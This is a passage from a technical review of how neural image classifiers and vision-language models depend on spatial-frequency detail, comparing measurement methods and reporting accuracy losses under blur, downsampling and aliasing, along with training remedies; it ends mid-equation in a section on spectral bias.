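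But the size of the drop doesn't measure how many of the original network's correct answers depended on fine detail. Testing the retrained network doesn't measure this either. It shows that high accuracy is possible without fine detail, but the original network may have used detail even for images it could have classified without it. A fairer test would replace the missing band with detail of normal strength that is unrelated to the class, as in the cats and dogs example. This is difficult with photographs, because detail borrowed from another picture may be evidence of that picture's class.

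The main methods for studying a network's use of frequencies differ in what they measure and in what can mislead.

| Method | What it measures | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on filtered images | Information in the band | An ordinary network may not use it |
| Accuracy on filtered images divided by ordinary accuracy | Sensitivity to removal | Filtered images are unfamiliar |
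| Fourier heat map | Sensitivity to one added wave | The same wave is relatively larger at high frequencies |
| Smallest change within a band that alters the answer | Sensitivity to the worst change | Features may span several bands |
| Noise confined to one band | Sensitivity to masking | Low contrast may already have reduced accuracy |
| Spectrum of adversarial perturbations | Where small changes do most damage | The result depends on the attack |
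| Phase scrambling in a band | Effect of losing positions in the band | Amplitudes still contain information |
| Predicting band strength from a network's layers | Whether the layers represent it | The classifier may not use it |

### Accuracy relative to unfiltered images

Networks differ in ordinary accuracy, so many studies divide the accuracy on filtered images by the accuracy on unfiltered ones. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, call the ratio normalized accuracy:

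N(r) = accuracy after low-pass filtering / accuracy on unfiltered images,

where r is the width of the square of frequencies that the filter keeps. They plot N against r for networks trained on 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures. If the curve still rises steeply at large r, they infer that the network relies more on high frequencies. By this criterion, a 6-layer ResNet relied more on them than a 200-layer one, because its curve was steeper between r = 40 and r = 50, or roughly 20 to 25 cycles per image.

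However, the slope measures sensitivity, which can differ greatly from the information lost. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the ratio for normally trained networks is 0.69 for VGG-19, 0.52 for ResNet-18 and 0.30 for DenseNet-121. If the numerator is instead the accuracy of networks trained and tested on low-pass images, the ratios are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.95. All three designs can do almost as well without the fine detail as with it, so the large differences between the first three ratios come from how the normally trained networks react to its absence.

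*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reduces the curve for each type of filter, low-pass and high-pass, to one number by averaging the ratio over cutoffs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum. This makes it easier to compare many networks, but the average doesn't show the frequency at which accuracy begins to fall. It also depends on whether a network was trained on blurred images, since that training can make blur familiar without necessarily changing how the network classifies sharp images.

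Guessing also inflates the ratio when there are few classes. A network that guessed at random on low-pass CIFAR-10 images would still get 10% of them right, about a third of DenseNet-121's 27.45%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the effect is negligible.

### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues leave the image's own frequencies in place and add a single wave. They perturb an image X as

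X̃ = X + r·v·U,

where U is a wave of one frequency and direction with an L2 norm of 1, v sets the size of the change, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They measure the error rate for each wave and plot the results as a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The CIFAR-10 test used v = 4 and 1,000 images. In one colour channel of 1,024 pixels, a wave of this size changes a typical pixel value by 4/√1024 = 0.125, or about 32 of the 255 brightness steps. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, but an adversarially trained one was much more robust to high-frequency waves. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, or about 18 brightness steps per pixel. Some waves of this size reduced accuracy to below 30%, though the objects remained recognizable.

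The waves used for the heat map all have the same absolute size, but a photograph's own fine waves are weak. Relative to the image's own content, the added wave is about eight times as large at 16 cycles per image as at 2, which may explain some of the apparent sensitivity to fine detail. A network may also fail because regular stripes across a whole photograph are unfamiliar, even if it gets no class information from that frequency.

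Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use a related measure, the margin. For a band S, it is the smallest L2 size of any change δ within the band that alters the network's answer F:

margin = min ‖δ‖, with δ in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x).

A small margin means the network is very sensitive to some combination of waves in the band. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across the spectrum. On ImageNet, they were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. The ImageNet result need not contradict the heat map, because Yin and colleagues plotted only the lowest ImageNet frequencies, up to 31 cycles in each direction, while the margin measurements extend towards the limit of 112.

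Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the margins came from the data or from the design of the networks by swapping the high and low frequencies of every image and training new networks. The margins on ImageNet largely swapped too. A ResNet-50 achieved 68.1% accuracy on these unrecognizable images, compared with 76.2% on ordinary ones. The data therefore determine much of the pattern, and margins are better evidence that a network has learned something from a band than a drop in accuracy is.

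Margin measurements can still miss features that don't lie within a single band. In a test with artificial data, only one of 100 directions contained class information. The median margin was 2.5 in that direction, 102 in a set of three uninformative directions, and 27.9 in three random directions. Measuring in random directions therefore largely concealed the network's dependence on the informative direction.

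### Noise confined to one band

Vision scientists have long used critical band masking to find out which frequencies people need for recognition. They add noise to one frequency band at a time and measure how much it takes to prevent recognition. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks.

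The experiment used 1,100 ImageNet pictures, converted to greyscale and reduced to 20% contrast, with noise added in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest, and the bands' centres ranged from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had one of four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 broad categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle".

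For each band, the threshold is the strength of noise that reduces accuracy to 50%. Subramanian and colleagues converted the thresholds to a scale from 0, for a band in which even the strongest noise was not enough, to 4, for one in which the weakest noise was. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven values:

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where x counts octaves upwards from 1.75 cycles per image. The fitted curve, which they call the channel, has three properties:

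- bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4), the width of the curve at half its height
- centre frequency = 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image
- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A − 4).

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and covered roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise outside this range hardly affected people, even at strengths that made networks fail. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow channels for striped patterns and letters. The networks' channels were wider. The narrowest, in a vision transformer, spanned 2.30 octaves, so its highest frequency was about five times its lowest. The widest, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, spanned 5.98 octaves, a factor of about 63 and nearly the whole range of the experiment.

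Subramanian and colleagues also compared the channels with shape bias, which they measured using pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People choose the outline's category in about 99% of cases, but most of the networks did so in 10% to 20%. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and the three channel properties together explained 51%.

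The relationship with adversarial robustness was different, in that only peak noise sensitivity was significantly related to accuracy under attack across all 76 networks. Subramanian and colleagues' attacks changed each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the common limit of 8/255. Among versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, the three properties together explained 66% of the variance. However, these versions covered only ten training settings, and three unrelated properties would explain about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance.

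The more robust versions of ResNet-50 had wider channels, which were even less like the human channel. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Their shape bias results fit this idea better than their adversarial training results.

Gavrikov and Keuper identify a flaw in the test that could explain part of the widening. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. Suppose one network classifies 90% of the low-contrast images correctly and another 55%. The first must lose 40 percentage points to reach the threshold, but the second only 5, so noise that has a weak effect in many bands can make the second network's channel look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divide each accuracy by the network's accuracy on noise-free low-contrast images. They also use the entire ImageNet validation set.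 The original test had only about 30 images for each combination of band and strength, so the standard error was about 9 percentage points when accuracy was near 50%.

They applied the corrected test to 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Many correlations that earlier studies had reported between frequency measures, shape bias and performance on altered images disappeared when all the networks had the same design. Some correlations differed in strength or direction between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Correlations measured across mixed designs, such as those Subramanian and colleagues reported for shape bias, may therefore partly reflect differences between the designs.

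Masking compares coarse and fine bands more fairly than the heat map does, because the noise has equal power in each octave, as a photograph roughly does. But noise both hides the information in a band and adds an unfamiliar pattern. A person who can still recognize an image despite noise at 5 cycles per image is probably not using that band, whereas a network that misclassifies the image may be reacting to the noise itself. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that even in people, masking a band and removing it give different results.

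### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

An attacker with a limited budget should concentrate on the frequencies where small changes do most damage. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use this to calculate what they call a reliance profile. They attack each image with projected gradient descent and a limit of 4/255, and keep only the perturbations that change a correct answer to a wrong one. They then take the Fourier transform of each perturbation τ and average the power over the three colour channels:

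P(u, v) = ⅓ Σ |F(τ_c)(u, v)|²,

where c stands for red, green or blue. Finally, they combine waves of the same frequency in all directions and calculate the share of power in each octave.

A linear classifier shows why this profile measures sensitivity rather than reliance. Suppose its score is the coarse content of an image plus 4 times the fine content, and a typical image has a coarse content of 5 and a fine content of 0.1. Fine content then contributes 0.4 to a total score of 5.4, or about 7%. But the most damaging perturbation of a given L2 size is proportional to the weights, 1 and 4, so 16/17 of its power, or 94%, is in the fine band. Someone who read the profile as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude that this classifier depends almost entirely on fine detail.

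The profile also depends on whether the powers of the waves at each frequency are added or averaged, because there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. If a perturbation had equal power in every wave up to 112 cycles per image, the top octave would contain 75% of the total with adding and 50% with averaging. A profile that rises towards high frequencies is therefore not enough to show a preference for them. Shao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing each network with a baseline network.

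Yin and colleagues warn that the spectrum of a perturbation depends on how the attacker constructs it. Shao and colleagues repeated their own analysis with other perturbation limits, with an L2 attack and with a simpler one-step attack, and obtained very similar profiles. This agreement makes their comparisons more reliable, but all these attacks follow the slope of the network's loss, so they would all find the same steep directions.

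### Scrambling phase in chosen bands

Phase scrambling disrupts a band without removing its power. For each wave, Shao and colleagues mix the original phase φ with a random phase φ_r:

φ′ = angle of [M·exp(iφ) + (1 − M)·exp(iφ_r)].

M depends on the wave's frequency. The phase stays the same if M is 1 and becomes random if M is 0. The program then rebuilds the image from the original amplitudes and the new phases. To preserve the human channel, Shao and colleagues set M to 1 at about 40 cycles per image and lowered it smoothly to 0.5 at 28 and 56 cycles.

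The altered image keeps its normal amount of fine detail, so the network is not tested on an image with a missing band. Edges lose their sharpness because their waves no longer line up. However, the amplitudes can still reveal the class, particularly if it has a distinctive texture. In the cats and dogs example, scrambling would remove no information about the class, because the two classes differed only in the strength of their fine detail. The scrambled band also resembles noise, which may be unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary photographs.

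Shao and colleagues scrambled everything outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images, to steer networks towards that band, and then tested the networks on ordinary images. The perturbation profiles moved towards the chosen bands, and more precisely than when the researchers filtered the images instead. This method can test whether changing a network's frequency preference changes its robustness, but it cannot show what a network trained on ordinary images relied on.

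### Reading frequency content from a network's layers

*Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) examines the activations inside a network instead of its answers. It studies three vision transformers: two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and one of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

They divided the spectrum of each greyscale image into 12 bands and calculated each band's share of the total power, leaving out the average brightness. For each layer they studied, they used 8,000 images to fit a linear formula that predicts these shares from the layer's activations. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and true shares on another 2,000 images, and they call this correlation accessibility.

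For the larger CLIP model on ImageNet pictures, average accessibility was 0.33 at the first layer, 0.71 in the middle of the network and 0.52 near the end. DINOv2 showed a similar pattern, with averages of 0.38, 0.75 and 0.60. Information about the spectrum is therefore easier to read from the middle layers than from the first layer, which processes each patch of the image separately.

The last step in CLIP compresses the activations into fewer numbers, and this reduction in size could lower accessibility by itself. Kitessa and Zhao therefore calculated the proportional loss of accessibility in each frequency band and subtracted the average loss caused by 20 random compressions to the same size. The remainder was close to zero, so CLIP's learned compression did not favour any part of the spectrum. DINOv2 does not compress its activations at the end, but its final summary of the image had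 an average accessibility of only 0.51, with the greatest losses at low to middle frequencies.

Accessibility can be high even if a network doesn't measure frequencies or use them to classify. Forests usually have more fine detail than clear skies, so a layer that distinguishes forests from skies can predict the spectrum fairly well from the subject alone. The 12 shares also add up to 1, so a layer that represents only how detailed a picture is overall could predict several of them. Kitessa and Zhao note that their method detects only linear relationships and cannot establish causes. The method also ignores phase, and therefore the positions of edges.

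## How accuracy changes when images lose detail

Blurring or shrinking a picture can lower a classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point or eliminate nearly all of it. The loss depends mainly on how much detail disappears, but also on how the experimenter shrinks and enlarges the picture. All the losses below measure the classifier's sensitivity to losing detail, not its reliance on that detail.

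### Early measurements

Dodge and Karam tested convolutional networks on degraded images in 2016. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dodge and Karam found accuracy begins to fall before a person can see anything wrong with the image. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C and related test sets, which cover 19 kinds of damage at graded strengths, including blur, noise, weather effects and pixelation. Papers that use these test sets sometimes call blur a "low-frequency corruption", as Hossain and colleagues do, although blur removes high frequencies.

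Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency*, tested a ResNet-101 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy on the original test images was 71.4%. With the mildest Gaussian blur (σ = 0.5 pixels), accuracy fell to between 59% and 66%, depending on how many neighbouring pixels the filter averaged. It was between 41% and 46% with σ = 1, and between 24% and 32% with σ = 1.5.

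High-pass filtering reduced accuracy to between 1.4% and 47%, but the filters differed greatly in severity. The one that gave 47% on TinyImageNet hardly affected a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.6%. That filter must have kept much of the coarse structure, so only the lower results show what happens when that structure is removed.

### Low resolution in vision-language models

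Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *LR0.FM*, using 66 versions of 10 vision-language models on 15 datasets. These models, which include CLIP and its successors, convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and caption match. This lets them classify pictures without training on the specific classes. The model converts a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, then picks the class whose list best matches the picture's.

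Pathak and colleagues shrank each image to a width of 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels and then enlarged it to the model's usual input size. Both steps used bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel as a weighted combination of nearby ones. The table shows the average accuracy over the 15 datasets for two vision transformers with about 150 million parameters each.

| Width in pixels | Highest frequency, cycles per image | EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 | MetaCLIP-B/16 |
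|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 112 | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| 128 | 64 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 64 | 32 | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| 32 | 16 | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 16 | 8 | 28.1% | 23.4% |

A picture 64 pixels wide keeps only about 8% of the waves in the original, but the EVA model's accuracy fell by just 4.4 points at that size. Halving the width again, to 32 pixels, removed the waves between 16 and 32 cycles per image and lowered accuracy by another 11.7 points. The next halving lowered it by a further 25.4 points. The finest detail in a photograph therefore contributes little to these models' accuracy, and most of the drop comes from losing much coarser waves.

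Pathak and colleagues measure relative robustness, the share of its full-size accuracy that a model keeps on shrunken pictures. Larger models generally did better. CLIP's ViT-B/16, with 150 million parameters, kept on average 53% of its accuracy at 32 pixels and 21% at 16 pixels, while ViT-L/14, with 428 million, kept 63% and 26%. Design also mattered, since CLIP's largest ResNet has 623 million parameters but kept only 44% and 12%. Models trained on data from DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered collection, generally did better than those trained on LAION-2B, although LAION-2B has over 500 million more image-caption pairs.

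Models built for larger inputs did slightly worse. A version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336×336-pixel images kept 61% of its accuracy at 32 pixels and 24% at 16. Pathak and colleagues suggest this is because the images have to be enlarged more.

Relative robustness can be misleading when a model is hardly better than guessing. ALBEF, an older model, identified 2.7% of aircraft correctly at full size and 1.0% at 16 pixels, where guessing among the 100 types gives 1%. Its relative robustness is therefore 37%, almost the same as the EVA model's average of 38% at that size, even though ALBEF had nothing left to lose. Pathak and colleagues correct the score as follows:

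Γ = γ · (1 − exp(−200·E²)),

where γ is relative robustness and E is the amount by which full-size accuracy exceeds guessing. For ALBEF and the aircraft, E is 0.017 and the corrected score is about 2%.

The correction can still leave an inaccurate model with a fairly high robustness score. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten classes, another version of ALBEF scored 17.4% at full size and 17.3% at 16 pixels. The correction lowers its relative robustness only from 99% to 66%, although the model is wrong about five times out of six. Readers therefore need the accuracies to interpret robustness scores.

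Averaging over datasets can also hide differences between them. The ranking of the 66 versions by average robustness at 16 pixels correlated at 0.99 with their ranking on ImageNet, but at only 0.26 with their ranking on EuroSAT. Pathak and colleagues raised the EuroSAT correlation to 0.49 by weighting the datasets, but a model's tolerance of low resolution in ordinary photographs is still a poor guide to its tolerance in satellite images.

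### Blur in very small images

Some images have little detail to begin with. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026) compares models that classify single cells from 303 colorectal cancer specimens, using 40×40-pixel images. The models are a small ResNet, a small vision transformer designed for images of this size (CustomViT), and UNI, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters that was already trained on other images. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each cell type and averages the results over the types, with 1 as a perfect score.

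| Blur σ, pixels | Amplitude left at 10 cycles per image | ResNet | CustomViT | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | 4% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Kagiyama and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, with stable scores up to σ = 0.4 and a clear decline from 0.8. The decline there is steep for the two transformers but small for the ResNet. Part of the apparent threshold comes from Gaussian blur itself, because doubling σ quadruples the exponent that determines how much of each wave remains. Relative to image size, a σ of 0.8 here is equivalent to about 4.5 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

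CustomViT, the most accurate network, also lost the most. Its score fell by 0.32 under the strongest blur, compared with 0.11 for the ResNet, but it was still well ahead. Someone choosing a network for a poorly focused microscope would therefore do better to compare the networks' scores on blurred pictures than how far their scores fell. Kagiyama and colleagues also blurred the original pictures before resizing them, which is closer to what a defocused lens does, and got nearly the same results.

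### Current multimodal models and people

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared people with 14 multimodal models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words, on blurred photographs. The models included Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which four people with normal vision each saw greyscale photographs for 200 milliseconds and named the object from 16 categories. There were eight levels of blur, and each model saw 160 photographs per level.

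Blur reduced every model's accuracy. Chen divided each model's total loss by the human loss and counted the two as equal if the 90% confidence interval of the ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25. Seven models met this standard, including all three from the leading companies. No model tolerated more blur than people did, although at one intermediate level Gemini named 61% of the objects correctly and people named 59%.

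The models and the people also made fairly similar mistakes. Chen measured how consistently two observers failed on the same photographs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The highest value between a model and people was 0.35, compared with 0.40 between two people. The best models in this kind of test therefore no longer fit the widespread view that networks fail on blurred pictures that people recognize easily. However, the human group was very small, and people might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to look.

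*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine smaller open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. On MMBench, which mostly tests perception, the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly when the pictures were clean. Shrinking the pictures to 15% of their size lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family. Strong JPEG compression lowered it by less than one point for the Qwen and InternVL families.

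These losses look smaller than they are, because the models answered over 40% of the MMBench questions correctly without the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by the accuracy the picture adds, about 47 points on average. On MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge, pictures add only about 12 points. Averaged over all types of damage, one model did slightly better there with damaged pictures than with clean ones, which suggests it was hardly using the pictures.

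*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests three models on twelve sets of questions. Many answers stayed the same through seven levels of blur, even after the outlines of objects could no longer be made out. Stable accuracy can therefore mean that a model doesn't use the image's detail, rather than that it handles blur well.

The choice of test pictures can also make accuracy losses look small. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a blur of σ = 2 pixels lowered the accuracy of small open models by 0 to 4 points. But the test used only 100 pictures, all chosen because two of the models had already answered them correctly, so difficult pictures were probably underrepresented.

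How much detail a model needs depends on the task. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), two leading models found a target letter among others even when downsampling had reduced the letters to smears a few pixels wide. Reading text requires more detail than this. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that most current models read at least 90% of the characters in clean computer-generated text when the letters were about 5 pixels high, while older models such as GPT-4o needed 6 to 8 pixels. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read only 27% correctly. A capital E needs five rows of pixels to show its three bars and two gaps clearly, which suggests that current models are close to the limit set by the pixels themselves. In photographs, where text is blurred, tilted or poorly lit, accuracy began to fall once the letters shrank to about 20 pixels high.

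Models sometimes miss detail that the picture contains. In *Know When to Zoom* (2026), enlarging the relevant part of the picture raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on small text from 72.4% to 81.0%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 50.7% to 82.2%. These models could evidently read the text but did not get enough usable detail from the whole picture. When the text was less than half the readable size, no model read any of the codes correctly.

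Measuring a model's accuracy on degraded images is more reliable than asking the model to predict it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models on images reduced in steps to 1/32 of their original width and height, and on images with blur and other damage. For nearly every model, the average accuracy loss of the other models predicted its loss better than its own forecast did.

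### Contrast sensitivity

Detecting a faint pattern is a simpler task than recognizing an object, which combines many abilities. People are most sensitive to patterns at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of the visual field, and less sensitive at lower and higher frequencies. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitivity varies with frequency in eight open multimodal models.

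They showed each model pictures of random noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies, with 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether there was a pattern. A picture of 256×256 pixels represented 4 degrees of the visual field, so the human peak corresponds to 16 to 24 cycles per image. For each frequency, they fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with the curve

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

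where α and β set its position and steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50%, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. A model that detects a pattern half the time at a contrast of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50.

The correlation between the models' curves and the human curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

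Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then removed one frequency band at a time from photographs in ten classes, adjusting the filters so that each removal changed the pixel values by the same total amount. For two InternVL3 models, accuracy fell most when the missing band was one the model was most sensitive to. Adding noise to the same bands had a similar but stronger effect. These results link detecting a pattern to recognizing an object, though two models from one family are little evidence for a general rule.

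With this method, a model inclined to answer "yes" will appear sensitive even if it detects nothing. Vision scientists usually avoid this problem by making people choose between two pictures. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues varied the wording of the question in 25 ways and found that some models' answers changed considerably. Some of the wordings also differ in meaning, since a picture can contain "noise" without having a "design".

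### Interpolation and false detail

Enlarging a shrunken image to fit a network's input can add false detail. The simplest method repeats each pixel. If a 32-pixel-wide picture is enlarged to 224 pixels, each original pixel becomes a 7×7 block, and the edges of the blocks contain frequencies above the small picture's limit of 16 cycles per image. For example, a real wave of 12 cycles also produces a false wave of 32 − 12 = 20 cycles, with about 60% of the real wave's amplitude. Bicubic enlargement produces a smooth picture and suppresses most of this false detail.

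Several results suggest that false detail does more harm than missing detail. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, reducing pictures to blocks at 20% of their original resolution lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points. In every model family, this was a larger drop than from shrinking the pictures to 15%, although the blocky pictures retained more information. Their results for glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, also fit this explanation. The mildest setting lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, but the Qwen and InternVL families lost less at stronger settings. Those settings apply more smoothing, which probably removes some of the false detail that the scrambling creates.

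Trying to restore lost detail can lower accuracy for the same reason. Super-resolution networks enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail. Pathak and colleagues applied five of them to pictures shrunk to 16 pixels, then passed the results to the EVA model. Accuracy was 25.0% with ordinary bicubic enlargement and between 8.8% and 20.9% with super-resolution. Four of the methods also reduced accuracy at 128 pixels, where there was little to restore. The invented detail may look convincing to a person but lead the model to choose the wrong class.

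Small differences in image preparation also affect measured accuracy. The 25.0% baseline comes from the same model and image size as the 28.1% in the table above, but Pathak and colleagues prepared the images slightly differently for the super-resolution comparison. This 3-point gap is as large as the effect of some proposed remedies, so accuracies from studies with different procedures are hard to compare.

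The largest loss reported by Saxena and colleagues is hard to interpret. Their "upsample" test lowered accuracy on MMBench by 26 to 34 points, which they attribute to interpolation artefacts. However, they give only the enlargement factor and do not say whether they then cropped the enlarged images back to their original size. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would remove most of the scene, and the missing content could explain the loss instead.

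### Training and test resolution

Enlarging an image also changes the scale of its patterns relative to the training images. An edge that was one or two pixels wide may become ten pixels wide, so filters that learned to detect sharp edges respond weakly to it.

For vision transformers, the remaining detail can be calculated from the patch size. When an image reduced to 16 pixels wide is enlarged back to 224, each pixel of the small image becomes 14 pixels wide. A ViT-B/16 patch is 16 pixels wide, so it covers little more than one pixel of the small image and looks like a smooth area of colour. If the image is reduced to 64 pixels instead, each patch covers between four and five of its pixels in each direction, which is enough for a simple edge or corner.

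The same arithmetic could explain why models built for larger inputs do worse. ViT-L/14 has patches 14 pixels wide. When a 16-pixel picture is enlarged to 224 pixels, each patch is as wide as one original pixel, but at 336 pixels it is only two thirds as wide. Pathak and colleagues also found that low resolution changes the activations in a network's early layers more than those in its later layers, as we would expect if the main difficulty lies in these first local patterns.

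Multimodal models can process images of many sizes, but resolution still affects their performance. In *Res-Bench* (2025), their performance on a task often rose and fell unpredictably as resolution increased, and their robustness to these changes depended strongly on the task.

### Aliasing inside a network

Networks also downsample their own internal signals. Many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group of neighbours. If the groups are non-overlapping pairs, this halves the resolution without the averaging that limits aliasing. As Hossain and colleagues explain, Zhang pointed out in 2019 that this violates the sampling theorem and proposed blurring the signal just before downsampling it.

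A short repeating signal shows the problem:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Taking the larger value of each successive pair in the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 gives 0 1 0 1. If the signal moves one place to the left, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and the result is 1 1 1 1. A one-pixel shift that a person would not notice therefore changes the output from an alternating pattern to a constant one.

Zhang's remedy splits the operation into steps. The network first takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 if the signal repeats. It then replaces each value with a weighted average, in which the value itself has a weight of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours has a weight of 1/4, and keeps every second result. The original signal now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 and the shifted one gives 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. The outputs still differ, but by 0.25 at each position instead of by 1 at every second position.

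The averaging therefore makes a network more stable under small shifts, but not completely stable. Vision transformers have a related problem, because moving a picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

Aliasing turns fine detail into false patterns. Blurred images contain less fine detail, so aliasing cannot by itself explain why networks fail on them. But a network trained on sharp images may have learned to use the false patterns that aliasing produces inside it, and blur would then remove those cues as well as the real detail.

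### Training on blurred or shrunken images

Adding degraded images to the training set is the most direct remedy and can restore most of the lost accuracy. Yedla and Dubey added one filtered copy of every training image, choosing a low-pass or high-pass filter and its strength at random. The results below are for filters that covered 7 pixels in each direction.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, with filtered copies | TinyImageNet, ordinary training | TinyImageNet, with filtered copies |
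|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.0% | 93.9% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Low-pass, σ = 1 | 26.0% | 89.9% | 43.6% | 60.0% |
| Low-pass, σ = 1.5 | 16.1% | 82.9% | 25.5% | 49.7% |
| High-pass, σ = 1 | 14.0% | 84.9% | 1.4% | 23.7% |

Accuracy on the original images fell by 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on TinyImageNet, but accuracy on the most heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images rose from 16% to 83%. Accuracy on blurred images recovered less fully on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and part of the remaining loss is probably due to information that the blur had destroyed.

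Yedla and Dubey used the same types and strengths of filter for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the networks would stay accurate under other damage, such as motion blur. Hossain and colleagues warn that this overlap raises scores on the matching type of damage but does not always help with unfamiliar types. Their method combines altered training images with an activation function that dampens unusually large signals inside the network. It improved on the best earlier accuracy by 5% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and by 7.3% on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet. They call the activation function "low-pass", but it acts on the size of each signal, not on spatial frequency.

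Retraining a large model on degraded pictures can damage what it has already learned. When Pathak and colleagues retrained the last four blocks of the EVA model, its average relative robustness at 16 pixels fell from 38% to 31%. They therefore left the original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, which adjust the representation of each patch at every layer. They trained the new parameters to make the model's output for a shrunken picture similar to the original model's output for the full-size version. The training pictures were generated from 7,000 captions and needed no class labels.

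The method raised the EVA model's accuracy at 16 pixels from 28.1% to 31.3%, and MetaCLIP's from 23.4% to 30.2%. At 32 pixels, EVA gained 0.6 points and MetaCLIP gained 4.0. At full size, EVA lost 0.6 points and MetaCLIP lost 1.5. The method is therefore worth using only when very small pictures are common, and even then accuracy on them remains far below the roughly 69% that both models reach at full size.

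Multimodal models benefit from similar training. *Res-Bench* reports that fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of resolutions makes their performance more consistent. On video frames with text no more than 20 pixels high, two models in *Hawkeye* that specialize in reading illegible text scored 14.2 and 9.9 points higher than the general models they were built from.

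## Spectral bias and frequency shortcuts

The detail a network responds to depends partly on what it learns first. Neural networks tend to fit smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman and colleagues described this tendency in 2019 as spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle. Frequency here means how fast a network's output varies as its input changes, which is different from the spatial frequency of a picture. Spectral bias therefore does not by itself imply that networks learn the coarse structure of pictures before the fine detail.

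### Why some functions take longer to learn

The standard explanation uses a simplified network whose outputs change in proportion to its parameters, known as the linearised case. Let e be the list of the network's errors on its training images, each error being the output minus the target. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the sum of squared errors. Each step changes the errors by

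Δe = −ηKe,

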